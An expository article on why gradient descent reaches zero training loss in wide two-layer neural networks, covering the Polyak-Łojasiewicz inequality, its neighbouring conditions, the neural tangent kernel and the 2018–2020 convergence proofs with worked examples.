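# Gradient descent on two-layer neural networks: global minima near the starting point and the local PL inequality

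## The PL inequality and two-layer networks

In a two-layer neural network, each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. The network's prediction is a weighted sum of the results. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions match a set of examples. The basic method is gradient descent, which moves all the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest. The error is not a convex function of the weights. It can have saddles, flat stretches and local minima that are not global, so gradient descent could in principle stop where the error is still high. Yet when a network has far more weights than there are examples, gradient descent often drives the training error to zero.

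Some explanations use the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality, a 1963 condition on how steep a function must be. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups proved that a sufficiently wide network satisfies a version of the inequality in a ball around a random starting point, and that the ball then contains a global minimum.

### The network and its loss

With m hidden neurons, the network maps an input vector x with d entries to the number

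f(x; θ) = (1/√m) · Σₖ aₖ σ(wₖ·x), with k running from 1 to m.

Here wₖ holds the input weights of neuron k, aₖ is the weight of that neuron in the output, and σ is the activation, a fixed non-linear function such as tanh or the ReLU, max(0, z). The symbol θ stands for all trainable weights. There are m(d + 1) of them if both layers train, and md if the output weights stay fixed, which many proofs assume for convenience. At a random start, the m terms of the sum have random signs, so the sum has a typical size of √m, and the factor 1/√m keeps the predictions moderate at any width.

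The training set has n examples, each an input xᵢ with a target yᵢ. The residual r(θ) is the vector of the n errors f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ, and the square loss is L(θ) = ½‖r(θ)‖². Gradient descent starts from some θ₀ and repeats the update θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ) with step size η. As the step size goes to zero, it becomes gradient flow, a smooth curve that follows the direction of steepest descent at every point. A network is over-parameterised when it has more trainable weights than examples. A network with 10 inputs and 1,000 neurons has 11,000 weights, so it can fit almost any training set of a few thousand examples exactly in many ways.

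How the loss responds to the weights depends on the Jacobian J(θ), the matrix of derivatives of the n predictions, with one row per example and one column per weight. By the chain rule ∇L = Jᵀr. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, base their analysis on this formula and on two numbers, α and β, that bound the singular values of J from below and above. The squared length of the gradient is then

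‖∇L‖² = rᵀJJᵀr = rᵀKr ≥ α²‖r‖² = 2α²L.

The n-by-n matrix K(θ) = J(θ)J(θ)ᵀ is the tangent kernel. Its entry for examples i and j is the inner product of the gradients of the two predictions, which measures how much a small step along one prediction's gradient changes the other prediction. If the smallest eigenvalue of K is positive, the loss gradient cannot be small while the loss is large. Over-parameterisation matters here because, with fewer weights than examples, K cannot have full rank and its smallest eigenvalue is zero.

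### The inequality and the geometric rate

A differentiable function L with minimum value L* satisfies the PL inequality with constant μ > 0 if, at every θ,

½‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μ(L(θ) − L*).

The kernel calculation gives an instance of the PL inequality. Wherever the singular values of J are at least α, the square loss satisfies the inequality with μ = α² and L* replaced by 0. The inequality requires a function to have a large gradient wherever its value is far above the minimum, so the gradient can be zero only at a global minimum.

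To get a rate of convergence one more assumption is needed, smoothness, which means that the gradient changes at a bounded speed. If H is the bound, then for any two points

L(θ′) ≤ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (H/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

Take a gradient step with η = 1/H and put it into this formula. The middle term contributes −‖∇L‖²/H and the last one +‖∇L‖²/(2H), so the step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2H). By the PL inequality that decrease is at least (μ/H)(L(θₜ) − L*). Subtract L* from both sides and repeat:

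L(θₜ) − L* ≤ (1 − μ/H)ᵗ (L(θ0) − L*).

This is a geometric rate, which the optimisation literature also calls linear. With μ/H = 0.01, about 460 steps cut the excess loss a hundredfold. The proof does not use convexity. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016) give it in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* and point out that it is simpler than the usual proof for strongly convex functions. Their non-convex example is x² + 3 sin²(x), which satisfies the inequality with μ = 1/32.

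The argument is even shorter for gradient flow, where the loss falls at rate ‖∇L‖². This rate is at least 2μ(L − L*), so the excess loss at time t is at most e^(−2μt) times its initial value. Ben Nejma (2025), in *Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality is essentially no more general than strong convexity*, recalls that the converse also holds. If this bound holds from every starting point, then comparing the rates at which its two sides decrease at time zero gives the PL inequality. For gradient flow, the PL inequality is therefore equivalent to uniform exponential convergence.

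Under the PL inequality, the number of gradient descent steps grows like H/μ, as it does under strong convexity. Yue, Fang and Lin (2023) proved in *On the Lower Bound of Minimizing Polyak-Łojasiewicz functions* that no method using only gradients can do better in general, since some smooth PL functions require on the order of (H/μ) log(1/ε) gradient evaluations to come within ε of the minimum. For strongly convex functions, by contrast, Nesterov's accelerated method needs only about the square root of H/μ, up to the same logarithm.

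### Three papers from 1963

Polyak (1963), in *Gradient methods for minimizing functionals*, received by its journal in July 1962, gave the inequality, which did not yet have its current name, as a sufficient condition for gradient descent to converge geometrically. He also showed that the iterates, and not only the loss values, converge geometrically to a particular solution. In the same year, Stanisław Łojasiewicz published a result in French, from a different area of mathematics, that a real-analytic function satisfies an inequality of this kind near any critical point, possibly with a different exponent on the gradient. A third 1963 paper, written in German by Leżański, used such a condition for gradient methods in Banach spaces, which are infinite-dimensional generalisations of ordinary space.

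Optimisers mostly worked with other conditions until 2016. In *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, a retrospective written for a test-of-time award, Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) recall that they began by asking which assumption gives the simplest proof that gradient descent converges geometrically on linear least squares. They first called their answer "strong invexity", then learned that the name was taken and, later, that the condition itself was more than fifty years old. One conference rejected their original paper, partly because of an error, before another accepted a corrected version. The term spread almost at once. They credit a colleague, Jérôme Bolte, with pointing them to Leżański while they were preparing the retrospective, but Polyak himself had already put Leżański's name first in *Gradient projection and conditional gradient methods for constrained nonconvex minimization* (Balashov,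 Polyak and Tremba, 2019), which uses the term "Ležanski-Polyak-Lojasiewicz condition".

The retrospective acknowledges that the PL condition can be hard to verify, since the sum of two PL functions need not be PL, and that μ can be tiny. Francis Bach remarked in 2015 that for convex problems the geometric rate might, over any realistic number of steps, be slower than the ordinary sublinear guarantee, which doesn't need μ. This concern also applies to networks, where the size of μ depends on the width.

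### Neighbouring conditions

Strong convexity is the textbook assumption behind geometric rates. A function is strongly convex with constant μ if for all θ and θ′

L(θ′) ≥ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (μ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

Minimising both sides over θ′ turns the left side into L* and the right side into L(θ) − ‖∇L(θ)‖²/(2μ), which gives the PL inequality with the same constant. The *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) by Garrigos and Gower reaches the same result by completing a square. The reverse implication fails, notably for over-parameterised models, because a strongly convex function has exactly one minimiser and these models usually have a continuum of exact fits.

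Two other conditions use dist(θ), the distance from θ to the nearest minimiser. The error bound requires ‖∇L(θ)‖ ≥ μ·dist(θ), so the gradient is large far from the minimisers. Quadratic growth requires L(θ) − L* ≥ (μ/2)·dist(θ)², so the loss is also large there.

PL implies quadratic growth, by an argument worth following because it also limits how far training can travel. Along gradient flow, the square root of the excess loss falls at the speed ‖∇L‖²/(2√(L − L*)). By the PL inequality ‖∇L‖ is at least √(2μ(L − L*)), so this speed is at least √(μ/2)·‖∇L‖. But ‖∇L‖ is also the speed at which the parameters move. Adding up over the whole trajectory gives

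length of the path ≤ √(2(L(θ0) − L*)/μ).

The flow therefore has finite length and ends at a minimiser, so the distance from θ0 to the nearest minimiser is at most the right-hand side. Squaring this bound gives quadratic growth with the same μ. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) also uses the gradient flow in its proof. *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares* (Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock, 2026) traces the argument to Otto and Villani in 2000, with a parallel in Łojasiewicz's own work.

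PL and quadratic growth together imply the error bound, again with the same μ. Conversely, smoothness implies L − L* ≤ (H/2)·dist², so an error bound with constant μ implies PL with constant μ²/H. PL and the error bound are therefore equivalent for smooth functions, up to the constant. Quadratic growth is weaker because it allows local minima that are not global, where gradient descent would get stuck. If the function is convex, all three conditions are equivalent.

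Rebjock and Boumal (2023), in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, proved that PL, the error bound and quadratic growth are also equivalent near a local minimum of a twice continuously differentiable function, with an arbitrarily small loss in the constant. They added a fourth equivalent condition, the Morse–Bott property, which requires the minimisers to form a smooth surface and the loss to curve upwards in every direction perpendicular to that surface. This is a good picture of an over-parameterised loss, where the exact fits form a curved valley floor with walls that rise quadratically. If the function is only once continuously differentiable, PL does not imply the Morse–Bott property. For example, the function x²y²/(x² + y²), extended by 0 to the origin, is PL and once continuously differentiable, but its minimisers form a cross, which is not a smooth surface.

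The conditions still differ farther from the minima. The 2026 retrospective by Karimi and colleagues compares ten conditions and gives counter-examples built with the help of the AI model Gemini. One, nicknamed the "toilet flush", is a function of two variables that is PL even though the downhill direction can point away from the nearest minimiser. Gradient descent on this function spirals in but still converges geometrically.

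### How restrictive a global PL inequality is

The inequality as stated must hold at every point of the space, and recent work shows that this is a strong requirement. Ben Nejma proved that if a twice continuously differentiable PL function has a bounded set of minimisers, then it has exactly one minimiser and is strongly convex around it. Criscitiello, Rebjock and Boumal had already proved this in a blog post. The proof is topological. Gradient flow carries every point of the space continuously onto the set of minimisers, so that set, like the space, can shrink continuously to a point. The set is also a bounded, smooth surface without an edge, and the only such surface that can shrink to a point is a single point, so the function has only one minimiser.

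The theorem gives only local information around the minimiser, as Ben Nejma says, so the word "essentially" in the title overstates its use for optimisation. The theorem also excludes the case of most interest for over-parameterised models, in which the minimisers form an unbounded set. For example, the function (y − g(x))², with any smooth g, is globally PL with μ = 2, and its minimisers form the whole graph of g, which can be arbitrarily curved.

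Boumal and colleagues also show that every infinitely differentiable, globally PL function on Euclidean space has the form L* + ‖φ(θ)‖², where φ is a smooth map whose derivative has full rank everywhere. Minimising such a function is therefore a non-linear least-squares problem. Its minimisers form a connected surface that can be continuously shrunk to a point. If that surface is a smoothly deformed copy of a Euclidean space, a change of coordinates turns the function into a convex quadratic. A function whose stationary points are all global minimisers need not be PL. For example, the only stationary points of (x²y − x − 1)² + (x² − 1)² are its two global minimisers, (−1, 0) and (1, 2), but these are not connected, so the function cannot be PL.

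The same structure holds under a weaker assumption. Sontag (2026), in *Smooth globally PŁ functions are nonlinear least-squares*, lets the constant μ shrink as the loss grows, provided that it stays positive on each region where the loss is below a given level. Logistic regression requires this weaker version. In his example, with two data points and one parameter, the loss grows without limit in both directions while its slope approaches 1 on one side and −2 on the other. Because the slope is bounded and the loss is not, no single positive μ satisfies the inequality everywhere.

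The structure is not guaranteed when the PL inequality holds only near the minimisers. Ben Nejma's example is the squared distance to a sphere, modified near the centre to keep it smooth. It satisfies the inequality away from the centre, yet its minimisers are the entire sphere, a bounded set with infinitely many points. A local inequality is much weaker than a global one, and a loss can satisfy it without being a quadratic after a change of coordinates.

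### Linear regression as the model case

In linear regression the prediction is f(xᵢ; θ) = xᵢ·θ, and the Jacobian is the data matrix X, whose rows are the inputs, so it does not change during training. Suppose there are more parameters than examples and the rows of X are linearly independent. Then α, the smallest singular value of X, is positive, exact solutions exist, and the loss satisfies PL with μ = α² over the whole space. The loss has smoothness constant H = β².

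Oymak and Soltanolkotabi use this case to introduce three properties that they then look for in non-linear models. The first is the geometric rate. One step of gradient descent changes the residual by

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηXXᵀ) rₜ,

so with η at most 1/β² its length shrinks by at least the factor 1 − ηα² each time. At η = 1/β² the loss falls by the factor (1 − α²/β²)² or better, slightly faster than the 1 − α²/β² that the general PL theorem guarantees.

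Secondly, gradient descent picks out one solution among infinitely many. Every gradient has the form Xᵀr, a combination of the rows of X. Training therefore never changes the part of θ that is perpendicular to all the inputs, and the total displacement from θ0 is perpendicular to the flat set of exact solutions. The limit is the solution nearest to the start,

θ∞ = θ0 − Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹r(θ0).

With a single example, whose input is (1, 2) and target is 5, the solutions form the line θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 5. At (0, 0) the residual is −5 and the gradient is (−5, −10), so one step with η = 1/5 lands on (1, 2), the point on the line closest to (0, 0). At (2, −1) the residual and gradient are the same, so the same step lands on (3, 1). Both solutions fit the example perfectly, and which one gradient descent reaches depends only on the starting point.

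The path is also nearly direct when α is close to β. For gradient flow, the bound on the path length becomes ‖r(θ0)‖/α. Since r(θ0) = X(θ0 − θ∞), ‖r(θ0)‖ is at most β‖θ0 − θ∞‖, so the path is at most β/α times as long as the straight line from start to finish. With one example, α equals β and the path is straight. If there are many nearly parallel inputs, α is small and the bound allows a path much longer than the straight line.

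All of this holds for any starting point, however far the weights move from it, because the kernel XXᵀ does not depend on the weights, whereas a network's kernel does.

### Why a network cannot be PL everywhere

The PL inequality implies that L = L* wherever the gradient is zero, so every stationary point of a globally PL function is a global minimum. Standard networks have stationary points that are not global minima, as Karimi and colleagues noted in 2016, and it is easy to write some down for two-layer networks.

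Suppose σ is tanh and both layers are trained. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output weight aₖ is a sum of terms that each have the factor σ(wₖ·xᵢ), and the derivative with respect to wₖ has the factor aₖ. If all weights are zero, all these derivatives are zero. The network then predicts 0 for every input and the loss is ½‖y‖². Gradient descent started there never moves, however large the loss is.

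With the ReLU, the loss can even be flat throughout an open region of the parameter space. Suppose that each input includes a constant entry equal to 1, the usual way to give neurons a threshold, and that every neuron has a large negative weight on that entry. Then wₖ·xᵢ is negative for every neuron and every example, so all neurons return 0, and they still do after small changes to the weights. The Jacobian is therefore zero throughout this region, and the loss is constant at ½‖y‖².

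In both examples Jᵀr = 0 although r is not zero, so J does not have full rank and the smallest eigenvalue of K is zero. Adding neurons does not prevent this, because one can set all of them to zero or switch them all off at any width. When both layers train, there is also no smoothness constant H that holds over the whole space, because the curvature of the loss in the direction of wₖ contains a term proportional to aₖ², which has no upper limit.

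For functions with stationary points that are not global minima, the 2016 paper describes an older approach that splits training into a phase of getting close to a minimum and a local phase with a guaranteed rate. Earlier analyses usually started the local phase where the function becomes strongly convex. Karimi and colleagues observed that it can start much earlier if the function only has to satisfy PL there. For x² + 3 sin²(x), strong convexity around the minimum at 0 is lost before x reaches ±1, while PL holds on the entire line. The gain is larger still for an over-parameterised network, because the loss cannot be strongly convex anywhere near a continuum of exact fits.

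The proof of the geometric rate uses the PL inequality only at the points θ0, θ1, θ2, … that gradient descent visits, and smoothness only on the segments between them. A dead region of the parameter space that training never enters does not affect the proof, so it may be enough for PL to hold where training goes.

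## 2018: the first proofs for wide ReLU networks

Experiments suggested that training avoids the bad stationary points of a network's loss, but in 2017 it was still unclear why. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. One network had a single hidden layer of 512 neurons and about 1.2 million weights, and was trained on 50,000 images. It reached 99.34% accuracy on the random labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Training used the same step sizes and other settings as for the true labels, and took longer only by a small constant factor.

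Random labels contain no regularity that could make the problem easy, so the explanation had to lie in the network, the inputs and the algorithm. Zhang and colleagues also constructed a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights that can fit any labels on n examples with d entries each. The construction proves that an exact fit exists, but not that gradient descent will find it. The experiment is better known for a different puzzle, which is why networks that can fit pure noise still predict well when the labels are real. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) begins its discussion of generalisation with this puzzle.

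Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied a sum of k ReLU neurons trained to imitate another network of the same form. They assumed Gaussian inputs and a target network with orthogonal weight vectors of length 1, which should make the problem easier. Even so, they proved with computer assistance that the square loss can have local minima that are not global for k between 6 and 20. In their experiments, training often ended in one, and more often in larger networks. Giving the trained network a few more neurons than the target made such minima much rarer, so a proof of convergence would probably have to use the extra neurons.

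### The tangent kernel and frozen neurons

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler named the tangent kernel K in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (June 2018). They studied networks of any depth as the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity. In this limit the kernel at a random start is deterministic, and for smooth activations it stays constant over any finite training time. Under the square loss the predictions then follow a linear differential equation, as in linear regression. They also proved that the limiting kernel is positive definite for inputs on the unit sphere if the activation is not a polynomial. Their theorems cover only the infinite-width limit, so they do not give a finite width at which gradient descent reaches zero loss.

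Two months later, Li and Liang (2018) proved a result for finite ReLU networks in *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data*. A ReLU neuron is active on an input x if w·x is positive. If the set of active neurons is fixed for each example, the predictions are linear in the first-layer weights, so the non-convexity of the first-layer problem comes entirely from neurons that switch on or off. Li and Liang observed that the wider the network, the fewer neurons switch within a given number of steps. They compared the true gradient with a "pseudo gradient", computed as if every neuron kept its initial activation pattern, and showed that the two agree for most neurons while the weights stay near their initial values. They also showed that the pseudo gradient is large unless the error is small.

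They studied classification with the cross-entropy loss, on data in which each class consists of a few tight clusters, well separated from those of other classes. If each example is treated as its own cluster, the analysis also covers arbitrary labels. In experiments on synthetic data with 1,000 training points, fewer than 10% of the activation patterns changed, and the weights moved by less than a tenth of their initial norm. Results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, were similar but less pronounced.

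The guarantee's one clear weakness is that the required width grows polynomially with 1/ε, where ε is the target error. In the simplified version of the proof, each step lowers the loss by an amount proportional to ε², rather than ε, as it would be under the PL inequality. The number of steps therefore grows like 1/ε², and the network must be wide enough for its activation patterns to last that long. As a result, the proof doesn't guarantee convergence to zero error at any finite width.

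### A kernel that counts active neurons

In October 2018, Du, Zhai and colleagues removed this dependence on ε for the square loss in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*. They train only the first layer. The output weights aₖ are fixed at random signs, +1 or −1, and the entries of each wₖ start as independent standard normal variables. All inputs have length 1 and the targets are bounded.

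The derivative of the prediction f(xᵢ; θ) with respect to wₖ is aₖxᵢ/√m if neuron k is active on xᵢ, and 0 if it is not. Since aₖ² = 1, the tangent kernel has the entries

Kᵢⱼ(θ) = (xᵢ·xⱼ) × (share of the m neurons that are active on both xᵢ and xⱼ).

This formula depends on the weights only through the activation patterns, so changing a neuron's weights, by however much, does not change K unless the neuron switches on or off for some example.

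As m grows, the share of neurons active on both inputs approaches the probability that a random Gaussian vector has a positive inner product with both. This probability is (π − φ)/(2π), where φ is the angle between the inputs in radians. The kernel therefore approaches a fixed matrix K∞, whose smallest eigenvalue Du and colleagues call λ0. For two inputs at an angle of 60°, K∞ has diagonal entries of 1/2 and off-diagonal entries of 1/6, so λ0 = 1/3. At an angle of 1°, λ0 is about 0.003.

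The eigenvalue is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. The proof assigns to each example i the function that maps a weight vector w to xᵢ if w·xᵢ is positive and to 0 otherwise. The entries of K∞ are the inner products of these functions, averaged over Gaussian w, so K∞ is positive definite exactly when the functions are linearly independent. Each function jumps across its own hyperplane, w·xᵢ = 0. Non-parallel inputs have different hyperplanes, so some point lies on the hyperplane of example i and on no other. Near that point all the other functions are constant. If a linear combination of the functions is zero everywhere, it cannot jump there, so the coefficient of function i must be zero. This holds for every i, so the functions are linearly independent.

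The condition is mild. Two identical inputs with different targets would make an exact fit impossible anyway, and adding a constant entry to every input before scaling to length 1 ensures that distinct inputs are never parallel. The size of λ0 is a greater concern. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, call λ0 > 0 a strong assumption because λ0 tends to zero as the training set grows. As the matrix's smallest eigenvalue, λ0 is at most the smallest eigenvalue of the two-by-two block for any pair of examples. For a pair at a small angle φ, the block's smallest eigenvalue is about φ/(2π). Among n points on a circle, some pair is at most 2π/n apart, so λ0 is at most about 1/n.

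### From infinite to finite width

At finite width, each entry of K(θ0) is an average over m independent neurons. Hoeffding's inequality therefore implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all n² entries are within order √(log(n/δ)/m) of their limits. The spectral norm of K(θ0) − K∞ is then at most n times this bound, so a width of order (n²/λ0²)·log(n/δ) is enough to make the smallest eigenvalue of K(θ0) at least ¾λ0.

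So a good kernel at the start requires only about n² neurons, up to the factor in λ0. The proof uses far more because the kernel has to stay good throughout training.

### Counting the neurons that can switch

Suppose every neuron has moved by at most R from its starting value. Since xᵢ has length 1, the product wₖ·xᵢ has changed by at most R. Neuron k can have switched between active and inactive on example i only if this product was between −R and R at the start. The initial product has a standard normal distribution, whose density is at most 1/√(2π), so this happens with probability at most 2R/√(2π), or about 0.8R. For R = 0.01, fewer than 1% of the activation patterns can have changed on average.

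An entry of K changes only if a neuron switches on one of two examples, so its expected change is at most 4R/√(2π). Summing over n² entries and applying Markov's inequality, which bounds the chance that a positive quantity far exceeds its mean, gives

‖K(θ) − K(θ0)‖ ≤ 4n²R/(√(2π)·δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. If R is a small constant times δλ0/n², the right-hand side is at most λ0/4, and the smallest eigenvalue of K(θ) is still at least λ0/2. The bound holds for all weights in the neighbourhood simultaneously, because the proof counts every neuron that could switch somewhere within distance R. This matters because the path of training depends on the random start, and a bound for one fixed set of weights would not cover it.

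The permitted movement R does not depend on the width.

### Falling loss and small movement

It remains to show that training does not move any neuron farther than R. Consider gradient flow. While the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least λ0/2, the squared residual falls at least as fast as e^(−λ0t). Neuron k moves with speed at most

(1/√m)·Σᵢ|rᵢ| ≤ √(n/m)·‖r‖,

because each example pulls on it with strength at most |rᵢ|/√m. As the residual shrinks exponentially, the total movement over unlimited time is finite:

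‖wₖ(t) − wₖ(0)‖ ≤ 2√n·‖r(θ0)‖/(√m·λ0).

The loss falls quickly if the neurons stay close to their starting points, and they stay close if the loss falls quickly. Du and colleagues avoid this circularity with a proof by contradiction. They choose m large enough that the movement bound is smaller than R, then suppose that some neuron reaches distance R. Until the first moment this happens, the kernel is well conditioned, so the movement bound applies and places the neuron closer than R at that moment, which is a contradiction. Therefore no neuron ever reaches distance R, and the loss falls exponentially for all time.

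The required width follows from comparing the two distances. The squared length of the initial residual is at most of order n/δ, again by Markov's inequality, so each neuron moves by at most order n/(√(mδ)·λ0). This must be less than R, which is of order δλ0/n², so m must be at least of order n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³). Extra neurons help because each one moves less to produce the same change in the predictions, while the distance at which neurons begin to switch stays the same.

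Gradient descent needs a further argument, as the gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a neuron switches and the smoothness bound behind the general PL theorem is not available. For each example, Du and colleagues separate the neurons that cannot switch within distance R from the few that might. Those that cannot switch change the prediction exactly as a linear model would. The others add an error, which is small because there are few of them. One step then gives

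‖rₜ₊₁‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ0 + e + η²n²)·‖rₜ‖²,

where e, of order ηn²R/δ, is the error from possible switches. With R small enough and η at most of order λ0/n², the two positive terms cancel no more than half of ηλ0. An induction over the steps replaces the argument by contradiction. If the loss has fallen at the promised rate so far, the neurons are still close to their start, and hence the next step lowers the loss at the same rate.

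### The theorem

The result for gradient descent is as follows. Let the inputs have length 1, with no two parallel, and let the targets be bounded. If the width m is at least of order n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³) and the step size η is at most of order λ0/n², then with probability at least 1 − δ over the random start

L(θₜ) ≤ (1 − ηλ0/2)ᵗ·L(θ0) for every t,

and no neuron ever moves farther than 4√n·‖r(θ0)‖/(√m·λ0) from its starting value.

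The labels can be arbitrary, which fits the random-label experiments, and the required width does not depend on the target accuracy ε. With the largest permitted step size, the number of steps is of order (n²/λ0²)·log(1/ε), whatever the width. Linear regression with the same kernel would need only about (n/λ0)·log(1/ε) steps, because the largest eigenvalue of K is at most n, which allows a step size of 1/n.

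The required width is very large. Since all diagonal entries of K∞ are ½, λ0 cannot exceed ½, and n⁶/λ0⁴ is at least 16n⁶. For 1,000 examples, that is at least 1.6 × 10¹⁹ neurons, before the unspecified constant and the factor for δ. Zhang and colleagues had fitted 50,000 random labels almost perfectly with 512 neurons, though with ten classes and stochastic gradient descent. For inputs on a circle, λ0 is at most about 1/n, so the formula grows at least like n¹⁰. Reducing the permitted failure probability from 10% to 1% multiplies the required width by 1,000.

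Much of this comes from the method of proof. The proof uses Markov's inequality twice, once for the switching neurons and once for the initial residual, and this produces the cubic dependence on 1/δ. The kernel bound adds up the changes in n² entries as if they all reinforced one another. Du and colleagues expected a finer analysis to need fewer neurons, and later proofs confirmed this. *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues, 2021) lists Du and colleagues' n⁶ alongside exponents of 2 and below.

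The paper also covers training both layers, though only for gradient flow. Training the output weights adds a second matrix to the kernel, built from the derivatives with respect to those weights. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue of the sum. The proof must also show that every output weight stays close to +1 or −1, which adds a logarithmic factor to the required width but leaves the convergence rate unchanged. Du and colleagues sketched the same approach for deep networks and conjectured that it would work. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proved this for residual networks, in which shortcut connections carry signals past layers, again by showing that a Gram matrix remains stable during training.

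### The experiments

Du and colleagues tested the mechanism on synthetic data. They drew 1,000 inputs uniformly from the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions and drew the targets independently from a standard normal distribution, so the networks could only fit noise. They trained networks of several widths for 100 steps of gradient descent with a fixed step size. At each step they recorded the training loss, the share of the mn activation patterns that differed from the start, and the largest distance any neuron had moved.

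Wider networks converged faster, and both the share of changed patterns and the largest movement fell as the width grew. The proof predicts both decreases, but the theorem's rate does not depend on m, so it does not account for the faster convergence. The researchers attribute this to K being more stable in a wider network, which keeps its smallest eigenvalue larger.

These results support the direction of each effect but not the size of the bound. The theorem requires a network of 10¹⁹ neurons, which no computer could hold, so all the networks tested were far too narrow for it to apply. The test data were also random points in 1,000 dimensions, which are nearly orthogonal and so favour a well-conditioned kernel, whereas real images are much more similar to one another.

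### A local PL inequality without the name

Du and colleagues follow the predictions instead of the weights and describe their tool as a "strong convexity-like property". They do not mention the PL inequality, but a lower bound on the kernel is a local PL inequality for the square loss. Wherever the smallest eigenvalue of K(θ) is at least λ0/2, the loss satisfies PL* (the PL inequality with L* replaced by 0) with μ = λ0/2. The exponential rate e^(−λ0t) for gradient flow is then the general rate e^(−2μt) from the PL theorem. Song and colleagues later gave a similar argument for smooth activations, explicitly assuming that the outer loss satisfies the PL condition.

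The inequality holds in the region where each neuron's weight vector is within R of its starting value. With m neurons, the total distance from θ0 can reach √m·R, which grows with the width. The Euclidean ball B(θ0, R) lies inside this region but is much too small to contain an exact fit. Moving the weights a total distance D changes each prediction by at most D, so removing the initial residual requires D to be at least ‖r(θ0)‖/√n. This lower bound is typically a constant, whereas R is of order λ0/n² or less.

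As the network widens, each neuron needs to move less, but the total movement needed does not shrink. Critics soon named this regime lazy training. Because ReLU neurons can switch on or off as their weights change, it is natural to measure each neuron's movement separately. With a smooth activation, the Jacobian changes gradually, so it is enough to consider an ordinary ball around θ0.

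## 2018 to 2020: a global minimum inside the ball

With a smooth activation, a proof can treat all the weights as one vector and bound how far it moves from θ0. The points that training will visit are not known in advance, so the proof uses a ball around θ0. If the PL inequality holds throughout a large enough ball, training stays inside the ball, which must contain a global minimum.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi proved theorems of this kind in 2018. In *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (2021, first circulated in 2020), Liu, Zhu and Belkin built a general account of over-parameterised models on the same idea and introduced the name PL*.

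### How far gradient flow can travel

The earlier proof that PL implies quadratic growth showed that √L falls by at least √(μ/2) for each unit of distance that gradient flow travels. That proof uses the inequality only at the current point, so the same bound applies wherever PL* holds with constant μ.

For the square loss ‖r‖ = √(2L), so each unit of distance travelled shortens the residual by at least √μ. Adding up from time 0 to time t gives

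‖r(θₜ)‖ + √μ · (length of the path up to t) ≤ ‖r(θ0)‖.

If PL* holds at every point on the path, the path's length is at most ‖r(θ0)‖/√μ no matter how long training runs, because the norm of the residual cannot be negative.

### Why the flow cannot leave the ball

Suppose PL* holds with constant μ in the ball B(θ0, R), and R is larger than ‖r(θ0)‖/√μ. Then the flow never reaches the boundary of the ball. Suppose it did, and let T be the first time. The flow is inside the ball until T, so the bound applies and the path up to T is at most ‖r(θ0)‖/√μ long, which is less than R. This is impossible, because any path from the centre to the boundary has length at least R.

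PL* therefore holds for all time, and the loss at time t is at most e^(−2μt)·L(θ0). The path has finite length, so the weights converge to a limit within ‖r(θ0)‖/√μ of the start. The loss is continuous, so it is zero at that limit. This proves that an exact fit exists without assuming it in advance.

The conclusion still holds if R is exactly ‖r(θ0)‖/√μ. By the combined inequality, a flow that has travelled a distance R has zero residual, so it can touch the boundary only at a solution. The loss outside the ball does not affect the path, even if it has dead regions or bad local minima there.

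PL* guarantees a minimum inside the ball only if the ball is large enough. For example, the loss ½(θ − 5)² satisfies PL* with μ = 1 on the whole line, including the ball of radius 1 around θ0 = 0, but that ball contains no minimum. The minimum is at distance 5 from θ0, which is exactly ‖r(θ0)‖/√μ.

For a network, a larger ball also has a cost. The constant μ has to hold at the worst point of the ball, so it can only fall as R grows. What the proof needs is some radius with

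R · √μ(R) ≥ ‖r(θ0)‖,

where μ(R) is the best constant for the ball of radius R. Sourav Chatterjee later turned this comparison into a convergence criterion in its own right.

### One data point

The smallest possible example shows how the condition depends on width. The training set has one example, with input 1 and target 1. The network has m linear neurons and predicts

f = (1/√m) · Σᵣ aᵣwᵣ,

and both layers train. Every aᵣ starts at 1 and every wᵣ at 0, so the first prediction is 0 and ‖r(θ0)‖ = 1.

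The derivative of f is wᵣ/√m with respect to aᵣ and aᵣ/√m with respect to wᵣ. With one example, the tangent kernel is a single number, the sum of the squares of these derivatives:

K(θ) = (Σᵣ aᵣ² + Σᵣ wᵣ²)/m = ‖θ‖²/m.

At the start ‖θ0‖ = √m, so K = 1 at any width. In the ball of radius R, the worst point is the one nearest the origin, where ‖θ‖ = √m − R. Hence √μ(R) = 1 − R/√m, and the condition becomes

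R(1 − R/√m) ≥ 1.

The left side is largest at R = √m/2, where it equals √m/4. At m = 4 it never exceeds ½, so the condition fails for every radius. At m = 16 the condition holds only at R = 2. The smallest radius that satisfies it shrinks as the network widens, to about 1.13 at m = 100 and 1.01 at m = 10,000.

The origin is a bad stationary point here, as it is in the tanh network. It lies at distance √m from the starting point, while the distance that training has to cover stays close to 1, so adding neurons moves the origin too far away to obstruct training.

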